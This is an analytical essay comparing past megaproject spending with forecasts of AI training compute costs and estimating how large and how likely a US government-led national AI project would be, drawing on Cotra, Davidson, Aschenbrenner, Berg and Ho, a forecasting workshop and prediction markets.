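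One forecast put Apollo's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion today. The figure came from Stine's comparison for the Congressional Research Service, where 2.2% is Apollo's share of federal outlays and 0.4% is its share of GDP. The correct equivalent is about $80 billion. A trend that doubles every 3.4 months would have reached that amount in February 2024, so the fivefold error changes the date by only eight months.

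Lohn and Musser also checked whether enough chips existed. They estimated that 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres, which they thought was probably too high. Even at that rate, a training run that stayed on the trend until the end of 2025 would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and might have broken already.

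### Davidson's ceiling and Aschenbrenner's lack of one

Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, based his ceiling on wages. About 60% of GDP goes to pay people for their work, so an economy in which AI did the thinking might spend a similar share on chips. He reduced this to 10% of world output, or very roughly $10 trillion a year, to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI labour would be cheaper. (One passage still uses 30%.)

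That ceiling covers all computing worldwide. Davidson thought a single run could use at most about a tenth of the world's compute, for example 30% of it for four months. The largest run could therefore cost up to 1% of world output, four times Cotra's cap.

He used past government efforts to estimate how fast spending could grow once governments and companies had recognised what AI was worth. He expected factory capacity, rather than money, to limit growth at that point. Munitions output in most of the countries he examined grew by 20% to 45% a year during the Second World War. Chips are much harder to make than shells, so he settled on 22% a year for the world's spending on computing. For research on better chips, he looked at American defence research, which grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research, which grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966 from a small base. Estimating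 growth rates is a better use of these precedents than setting a spending cap, because they show directly how fast an industry or a research field can expand when money is plentiful.

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same history to argue that AI spending was nowhere near a limit. He called the 0.4% of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at their peaks "surprisingly small". He pointed to British railway investors, who spent about 40% of a year's GDP over the 1840s, and to American borrowing in the Second World War, which exceeded 60% of GDP. He made separate forecasts for the largest training cluster (the linked chips that train one model) and for AI investment worldwide.

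| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Its power use | AI investment worldwide in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

Building a cluster and using it for one training run have different costs. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster for GPT-4 cost about $500 million to build, whereas renting the same chips for the run would have cost about $100 million. He preferred the larger number because nobody can rent one of the world's biggest clusters for just three months, and because developers also need the cluster for experiments and failed runs.

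His precedents support the early rows of the table better than the last one. The $8 trillion in the last row was more than a quarter of American GDP when he wrote, while spending on the British railways averaged about 4% of Britain's GDP a year. Of his precedents, only wartime borrowing and China's total investment, which he put at over 40% of its GDP, are on that scale, and both cover a whole country's effort.

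| Forecast | Ceiling | What it covers | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 1% of American GDP | One AI experiment | The Manhattan Project and Apollo |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Computing for one training run | The Manhattan Project and Apollo |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | None fixed, with Apollo as a milestone | Computing for one training run | Large science projects |
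| Davidson, 2023 | 10% of world output | All computing worldwide | Share of output paid in wages |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | None | The largest cluster, and the whole industry | Railways, telecommunications and war borrowing |

### The forecasters who expected little growth

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

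The median superforecaster predicted that the largest AI experiment in 2024 would cost $35 million. Hadshar calculated from the 2024 and 2050 forecasts that superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's model. At the slower rate, the largest experiment would cost about $300 million in 2050 and would not reach $200 billion until about 2130.

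Assuming such slow spending growth substantially delays the forecast arrival of transformative AI. With the superforecasters' numbers, the median date in Cotra's model moves from 2050 to about 2090, and spending growth accounts for more of the change than any other input. Hadshar made a similar comparison with an Epoch AI model that assumed spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, compared with the superforecasters' range of 6.4% to 11%. Using their forecasts for spending and algorithms moved that model's median from 2036 to 2065.

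The superforecasters expected so little because training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and developers appeared to be running short of text to train on. Some also expected better algorithms to make large runs unnecessary.

One team cited Carey's calculation that, if the old trend continued, an experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. This was a good reason to expect the trend to break but a weak reason to expect low spending, because costs could still rise a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1 billion, and remain far below that limit. Teams with higher forecasts tended to follow Cotra in assuming that spending would rise towards the level of past megaprojects.

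### Training runs against the record

The table compares each forecast with the nearest matching quantity. The costs of runs are for computing only.

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Growth trend in the largest experiments | Ends by mid-2024, at $200 billion or less | Stalled by 2020, below $10 million |
| Lohn and Musser | Growth trend in the largest runs | Breaks by about 2024 | Had already broken |
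| Superforecasters | Largest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | At least $191 million |
| Cotra | Largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | Over $140 million, probably under $1 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Largest run in 2025 | $380 million | Over $140 million, probably under $1 billion |
| Aschenbrenner | Largest cluster in 2026 | 1 gigawatt, tens of billions of dollars | About right |
| Aschenbrenner | AI investment worldwide in 2026 | $500 billion | Almost $1 trillion |

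Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but it did not end because spending reached the scale of the Manhattan Project. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, used only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years earlier. It probably cost about $4.6 million, less than a forty-thousandth of Carey's ceiling. Brockman's five more years of growth at the old pace did not happen either. At that pace, the largest training run would have used nearly 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2021, but the largest runs probably did not pass that size until around 2025.

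Costs then started rising again. EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)* cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the leading training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise tenfold every 2.6 years, about half as fast as Carey extrapolated.

The superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was out of date before they submitted it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, midway through the tournament, but OpenAI did not announce it until the following March. The question covered unreleased models, and Cotra had warned that the most expensive training run at any time was likely to be one that nobody outside the company knew about, but the forecasters do not seem to have allowed for this. The $300 million they expected in 2050 would pay for about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP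 at this year's prices, and developers have probably exceeded that already.

The superforecasters also underestimated AI on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from the tournament, though not the one on spending. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests, while experts in the field had given 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended each trend.

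Cotra's figure, by contrast, was probably too high, by a factor of up to seven, since $1 billion would have bought a run of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 2025 prices. She had already become more doubtful of it in 2022. Her error for 2025 could be as large as the superforecasters' for 2024, but their forecast of growth was much less accurate than hers. Costs have doubled about every nine and a half months since 2016. She assumed they would double every six months up to 2025, while the superforecasters' doubling time was 8.4 years, more than ten times the actual one.

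Slower growth in the compute used for single training runs did not mean that demand for compute was weak. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that the compute used for the largest models was growing more slowly, and suggested that demand for such models was slowing too. But OpenAI's stock of compute then grew about fourfold in 2025.

### Totals against the record

Total AI spending in the United States has already exceeded 1% of GDP. Neither Carey nor Cotra used that figure as a cap on the whole industry, but readers might if they compare the industry's total with the Manhattan Project's peak. A programme's yearly budget is most comparable to one developer's yearly spending, and OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute this year is only 0.15% of GDP. No developer has yet spent enough to test the limit on this measure either.

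Whether spending has passed Carey's $20 billion ceiling for companies depends on which spending is counted. No training run has cost close to that much, but OpenAI now spends more than twice that amount on compute each year.

A cap of 1% of GDP on one run also implies far higher spending overall, at a level for which neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo is a precedent. American GDP is now about $34 trillion, so a run at the cap would cost about $340 billion. If a run can use at most a tenth of the world's compute, as Davidson assumed, the world would have to be using at least $3.4 trillion of compute a year, or 10% of American GDP.

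Aschenbrenner's forecast for total investment was too low by about half, and investment has reached the $1 trillion he expected in 2027 roughly a year early. His cluster forecast for 2026 looks about right. By the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana was providing Anthropic with the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, half of what he forecast for a year later. A gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs around $41 billion.

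At that price, though, the 100-gigawatt cluster he expected around 2030 would cost more than $4 trillion. It would also need over half the capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to add by the end of 2032. More efficient chips could provide the same computation with less power, but a single site of that size by 2030 looks very unlikely.

Davidson's ceiling of 10% of world output is about twelve times current AI investment, so it remains untested. His growth rate of 22% a year looks slow beside technology companies' capital expenditure, which roughly doubled in 2026. The two rates are not quite comparable, because his covers all chips, and AI chip production can grow faster for a while by using factory space that now makes chips for phones and computers.

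### What newer forecasts use

The old formula can be updated with this year's prices, at which a training run of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP costs about $0.18 to $1.8 billion. If costs keep rising by a factor of 2.4 a year, a run would reach 1% of GDP in six to nine years, between 2032 and 2035, and 0.4% about a year sooner. Most newer forecasters instead consider obstacles that would slow spending before then.

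One such obstacle is time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger investments take longer to carry out. A developer can rent chips worth less than $30 million almost immediately, but buying $30 million to $1 billion worth takes about six months. A $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one or two years. An investment of $10 to $30 billion requires a very large site or a power plant, which takes two or three years, and anything larger requires chip factories to expand. Each tenfold rise therefore takes longer than the last, so growth slows gradually instead of stopping at a ceiling. The Manhattan Project had some of the same delays, but Groves could shorten them with wartime priority orders.

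Power was already the main limit in Aschenbrenner's forecast. He argued that money was easier to find than a site with 10 gigawatts of electricity, since American power generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. He was less worried about chips. He estimated that AI chips took up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so factories could switch from other products. But the growth he forecast would require about four times TSMC's 2024 advanced capacity by 2030.

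Forecasts of what companies will spend use AI revenue as a guide instead of past programmes. Aschenbrenner expected a large technology company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026, which he thought would persuade such companies to invest hundreds of billions each. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed that level in August, but neither company had reached it alone. Revenue is a more flexible limit than a share of GDP because it grows if the products succeed. It could also fall short, as Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 suggests.

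CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, likewise based its limit on what large technology companies could afford. It projected that these companies could pay for about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4 without government help. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. It could grow further if spending exceeded what the companies could afford.

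## How large, and how likely, would a national AI project be?

An American AI project funded at the share of GDP that NASA received at the height of Apollo could train a model several hundred times larger than any whose size is publicly known. But companies already spend more than that share, so a government would now add more by pooling their chips than by buying its own. Groups of forecasters mostly expect companies to stay in charge of AI development. Since 2025, their estimates of the chance that a government project builds the first highly advanced AI system have ranged from 11% to 34%.

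### Berg and Ho's two routes

In July 2025, Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if the government started a national AI project, pooled AI companies' compute and spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

The first route starts with money. NASA took 0.8% of GDP in its peak year, which was $244 billion in the 2025 economy, and Berg and Ho supposed that the project would spend that much in each of three years. The combined speed of the chips it could buy is

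80% × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP a second per dollar = 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP a second.

The 80% is the part of the budget that goes on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, on the assumption that each year's chips do 30% more computing per dollar than the last. The final number is what a dollar spent on H100 chips bought in 2025. The size of the training run is then

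1.7 × 10^22 × 2 × 40% × 8.64 million seconds = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

The chips run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic used in the first formula. A real run achieves about 40% of their top speed, and 8.64 million seconds is 100 days. The budget would buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s.

The result is proportional to the budget. A project with Apollo's share, just under 0.5%, could afford a run of about 0.7 × 10^29 FLOP, and one with the Manhattan Project's 0.4% could afford 0.6 × 10^29 FLOP.

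The second way to estimate the project's size is to count the chips that would be in the country anyway, whatever the project's budget. Berg and Ho used Nvidia's sales to estimate that the United States already had $99 billion worth of AI hardware, after depreciation, and would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the total would be 27 million H100-equivalents. They calculated that a government that pooled all of them for 100 days could do a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

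That looks too high. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so on the first route's assumptions

27 million × 2 × 10^15 × 40% × 8.64 million seconds = 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP.

Reaching 3 × 10^29 would require the chips to run at 64% of their top speed. The error makes little difference, because Berg and Ho's headline figure is 2 × 10^29, which is between their two results and close to the corrected one. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest model of known size when they wrote.

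They thought a national project would bring a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP forward by about two years. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 3, released in February 2025, it would reach that level in the second half of 2029. Epoch AI now estimates that growth since 2020 has been about fivefold a year. At that rate, companies would reach it by the end of 2028 without a national project, so the project would save only a year.

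Berg and Ho took money and political support for granted, and they acknowledged leaving out several other obstacles. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start a project, but it would also threaten the supply of chips. Developers prepare for a very large training run with a series of smaller ones, which takes time however many chips they have. This may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. The estimate also leaves out how much such a large buyer would push up the price of chips.

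### Would 7.4 gigawatts be enough?

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They concluded that electricity would not be the main obstacle, because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027. The chips would probably need more than twice as much power as Berg and Ho calculated.

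Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts can be retraced from their notes. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts a chip, and cooling and other overheads add 10%. At that rate, 27 million chips would draw 38 gigawatts. Newer chips do more computing per watt, and Berg and Ho assumed an improvement of 40% a year, which might halve the total to about 19 gigawatts. To reach 7.4, they must then have multiplied by 0.4, the utilisation listed among their assumptions.

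In the formula for the training run, utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves, and 0.4 is a sensible value. It is the wrong number for power, because a chip working at 40% of its top speed still draws most of its full power. Without that factor, the requirement is

7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts.

Figures from real data centres give a similar result. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 30 gigawatts. If the average chip in the pool were 40% to 100% more efficient than OpenAI's were then, the total would fall to between 15 and 22 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that those 15 million need over 10 gigawatts, which implies at least 18 for 27 million.

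The correction weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion, because the gas plants planned for 2027 would supply less than half of the corrected requirement of 18.5 gigawatts. As an alternative, Berg and Ho suggested expanding a data centre site at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and requisitioning electricity from nearby power stations. They estimated that this would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. Supplying 18.5 gigawatts would take about 10% of Texas's capacity or 29% of Pennsylvania's, which would noticeably affect households and factories.

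Berg and Ho estimate that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, and even $20 billion would be small compared with the cost of the chips. Construction time would be a bigger obstacle than money, since power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. The project could avoid much of this delay by spreading the training run over many sites that already have power. Berg and Ho deliberately tested the hardest case, with all the chips in one place.

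### The estimate with 2026 data

Since Berg and Ho wrote, private AI spending has overtaken the budget they imagined for a national project. With US GDP at about $34 trillion, that budget of 0.8% of GDP would now be $270 billion a year, while the American AI build-out costs $440 billion.

Suppose the government nevertheless bought its own chips, spending $270 billion a year from 2027 to 2029. If computing per dollar has kept improving by 30% a year, Berg and Ho's formula gives about 32 million H100-equivalents and a training run of 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP. But the project would reach that size only at the end of 2029. By then, even if the world's working stock of AI chips had only doubled each year from 16 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, it would be around 250 million, and the government would own about an eighth as much as everyone else combined.

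Pooling chips that already exist would be much faster. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is roughly the share the American government could access, though it includes some chips abroad and omits those of smaller American owners. Epoch AI also expects the world's compute to grow two- to threefold a year if spending keeps growing as it did last year. The table applies both figures to the 16 million and keeps Berg and Ho's assumption of 100 days at 40% of top speed.

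| Scenario | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, chips bought with 0.8% of GDP, 2025 to 2027 | 17 million | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Berg and Ho, all American chips at the end of 2027 | 27 million | 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP (they gave 3 × 10^29) |
| Chips bought with 0.8% of GDP, 2027 to 2029 | 32 million | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Five frontier developers' chips, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 0.4 × 10^29 FLOP |
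| Five technology companies' chips, end of 2026 | 23 to 34 million | 1.6 to 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Five technology companies' chips, end of 2027 | 45 to 100 million | 3 to 7 × 10^29 FLOP |

American companies will therefore own roughly the number of chips that Berg and Ho expected, but about a year sooner. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is nearly possible now, if the owners stop using their chips for anything else.

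The main weakness of measuring a project by its largest possible training run is that nobody would want to use all their chips on one run. OpenAI could have carried out a run of 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP with the chips it had at the end of 2025. The largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twenty-fourth as much. Developers need their chips for other work. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between serving customers and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government could order every chip to be used on a single run, but it would lose the experiments researchers need to learn how to make that run work.

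### What a state would add

Extra public money would speed up AI development less than past state-led programmes suggest. A public budget of $270 billion a year would raise American spending on AI by about 60%. If chip factories could meet the extra demand, which is doubtful because memory prices have already tripled, the additional compute would equal five to eight months of growth at current rates. Doubling the build-out would cost the government 1.3% of GDP a year, three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Public money would matter far more if investors lost confidence and stopped funding AI. A budget the size of NASA's in the 1960s could then keep more than half of the present build-out going.

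Pooling has a larger effect on what a single team can do. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.62 million. One project with all of these would have

6.1 million ÷ 1.74 million = 3.5 times

as much compute as the largest developer. Berg and Ho had estimated a gain of four to five times. At the recent growth of training runs, a factor of 3.5 is worth nine to eleven months, and it requires no new chips. The ranges around these estimates are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The government would also have to deal with more than the developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

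A state's third advantage is priority over other buyers. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can make suppliers fill government orders first, as Groves could during the war. The government invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies need this help to get turbines, transformers and grid connections, but they hardly need it to assemble computers, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months. The act is much less useful for getting chips, because the president cannot give orders to factories in Taiwan.

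Advocates of a government project mainly give other reasons. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that a company's chief executive should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. A government could act on either concern with a modest budget, so the size of past programmes is weak evidence of whether it will.

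### Five reference classes

The most careful attempt to estimate the likelihood of a national AI project is a forecasting workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) asked who would build the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. In principle, judges could test a system by comparing ten weeks of work by teams without modern AI with one week of work by teams using the system, without knowing which was which.

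Under their definition, a project was government-led only if the US government decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. A project would not count if the president could halt a company's training run but never received the model, or if a law only required companies to hand over a copy once they had finished.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney then collected 35 past American innovations, sorted them into five reference classes and worked out how often the government had led.

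| Reference class | Led by the government | Reason to include AI |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% | It may need more money than one company has |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | It is difficult and the payoff is uncertain |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% | It has both |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It will affect many industries |
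| Historically important AI systems | 23% | It continues the same line of work |

A forecaster who thinks of AI as a megaproject would start at 78%, and one who thinks of it as more AI would start at 23%. Both would be using real history correctly. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also built a tool that let participants weight the classes. With equal weights it gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. (The plain average of the five shares is only 52%. The tool instead used a regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, and applied the result to a technology with all five.)

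The shares are based on few cases. The 78%, for example, may be seven projects out of nine, in which case reclassifying one project would change it by 11 percentage points. The shares also depend on which technologies were included. Because the workshop's question was about the United States, Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out general-purpose technologies that arose in several countries, including railways, electricity and the car. Private companies did much of the work on all three, so including them would probably have lowered the 40%.

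The larger difficulty is that each reference class assumes a reason why governments take charge. Megaprojects are included because only governments used to be rich enough to fund them. That is no longer true at this scale, since OpenAI alone plans to spend 0.15% of GDP on compute this year, which is above the threshold for a megaproject. The class therefore overstates the chance that a government takes charge of AI. Past AI systems understate it, because most of them were cheap and none threatened the military balance. If officials come to see AI mainly as a weapon, the dual-use class will be the better guide, but we can't tell from the data whether they will.

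### What the participants expected

Eleven people took part in the three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on American AI policy, with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. They first made forecasts alone, then saw one another's forecasts and the historical data, discussed them, and forecast again.

The forecasters and policy experts gave an average 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States built one by the end of 2035. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Neither group's estimate is clearly more reliable. Skilled forecasters tend to beat experts on questions about the next year, but there is little evidence about longer periods, and they did badly on AI in the 2022 tournament. The policy experts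 had inside knowledge of the government, which may also have led them to expect more of it.

Participants were very unsure. Each gave a range they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11% to 61%.

They also said what form a government-led project would take:

| Form | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories, led by the government | 14% |
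| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised during development | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

Participants judged a consortium most likely largely because they doubted that the government would want to pick a winner among the companies. One pointed out that a consortium might need only coordination, not a large appropriation from Congress. It would also pool the most compute, whereas a contract with one company would pool none. The most likely version of a national AI project is therefore one in which the state adds organisation and hardly any money.

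Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project if the government led it. The corresponding share in the historical cases was 77%, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney had not calculated it in time to show participants.

Participants' final forecasts stayed close to their first ones, although the historical data implied much higher figures. Eight of the eleven raised their forecasts because of the data, most of them only slightly. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report an R² of 0.9, which means that differences between people's first forecasts account for about 90% of the differences between their final ones. The R² alone would not prove that the data had little effect, because it would be just as high if everyone had raised their forecast by 20 points.

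Participants had some good reasons not to change their estimates further. The shares for the five classes differ by as much as 55 points, so they can support almost any opinion. Participants who named the class that had persuaded them mentioned megaprojects three times, dual-use technologies twice and ambitious science once. Nobody mentioned past AI systems, the class with the lowest share. Most of their objections also concerned factors that historical frequencies leave out. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role because it believes in markets or lacks expertise. Four argued that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it.

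Most participants did not become much more or less certain either. On the main question, the average width of their ranges went from 49 to 50 percentage points. The two most sceptical participants were exceptions. Their narrow ranges widened, from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%, while some other participants' ranges shrank.

### Aschenbrenner's deadline and the forecasting sites

Aschenbrenner was far more certain, writing in June 2024 that "some form of government AGI [artificial general intelligence] project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the Defense Department, rather than be nationalised outright. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars.

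Aschenbrenner's argument relies on two precedents for sudden government action. In early 2020 American officials were still playing down Covid-19, but within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The Manhattan Project also began slowly. Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in a 1939 letter, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his experiments, and the full effort did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, to make the government act just as suddenly.

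The precedents show that a frightened government can spend quickly. They are weaker evidence that it will take over the work, since most of the Covid money went to households and businesses, and private companies made the vaccines. They also support the workshop's sceptics, because the government did not take the atomic bomb seriously for more than two years, and a delay that long could let a company finish first.

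The political half of the prediction has not come true so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an assessment of his forecasts up to 21 May 2026, found that most of his technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The Genesis Mission, which supports scientific research, does not meet the workshop's definition. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still up to two years away.

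Opposition has also become more organised. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technology prompts calls for state control, and that AI is the latest case. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, whereas Aschenbrenner described AGI as "more like nukes than the internet".

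Forecasting websites give lower probabilities than the workshop on its central question. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cited a 13% chance for a government project from *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), a question on Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts. That forecast had risen to 15% by July 2025, compared with 76% for a for-profit company. On a similar question about the first AGI, Metaculus showed 11% for a government project in late October 2026, the same as in the summer of 2025.

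Other forecasting questions cover government control more broadly. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% in November 2025. The odds were higher on Kalshi, where people bet real money. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* recorded them at 37% in March 2026, and Octagon AI recorded them at 40% in June. A play-money market based on Aschenbrenner's description, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, stood at 35% in January 2025.

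| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 2025 | US government leads the first AIR-10, if it is American and arrives by 2035 | 34% |
| Metaculus | Cited in 2025 | A government develops the first transformative AI | 13% |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | A government project develops the first AGI | 11% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | US government takes control of any American AI company or project before 2029 | 20% |
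| Kalshi | June 2026 | US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% |
| Play-money market | January 2025 | A project on Aschenbrenner's terms before 2029 | 35% |

Kalshi's 40% is compatible with the 11%, because the bet would pay out even if companies had done the work. The government could seize a small company, or take over a large one after it had built AGI. The gap between Metaculus and the workshop is harder to explain. The Metaculus question counts governments anywhere, including China's, and has no 2035 deadline, so its number should, if anything, be higher. Either the two groups disagree about the American government, or the small workshop happened to include several people who thought a project likely.

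Metaculus forecasters expect a government to launch a major AGI project. In July 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was June 2027, with a 12% chance of no launch before 2050. By late October 2026, the median had moved to February 2028. If the chance of a launch at some point is roughly 88%, and the chance that a government project reaches AGI first is 11%, then such a project, if launched, has about a one in eight chance of being first. This estimate is rough because different people answered the two questions and a launch could come after AGI exists. Some of the forecasts are also out of date. In October 2026, a quarter of the forecast probability was still on dates before 10 July 2026, although no project had clearly qualified by then.

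Even if a government launches a project, companies may pass AIR-10 before it is ready. Metaculus' median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, less than three years after its median date for a launch, whereas the Manhattan Project took three and a half years from the start of the full effort to its first test. A government could save time by taking over companies' work in progress, but companies may still get there first because AI systems already do part of their research and AIR-10 is a lower bar than AGI.

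For that reason the workshop's 34% now looks somewhat high. Another year has passed without a government-led project, and the participants' worry about speed has become more pressing. A chance of 10% to 25% seems more reasonable for the first AIR-10. The historical figure of 59% is the least useful, since it gives full weight to expensive projects of a kind that companies could not afford then but can now. A security crisis could quickly make all of these numbers too low, as Aschenbrenner expects. They also exclude the outcome that three of the participants thought more likely, in which a company builds the system and the government acquires it afterwards.
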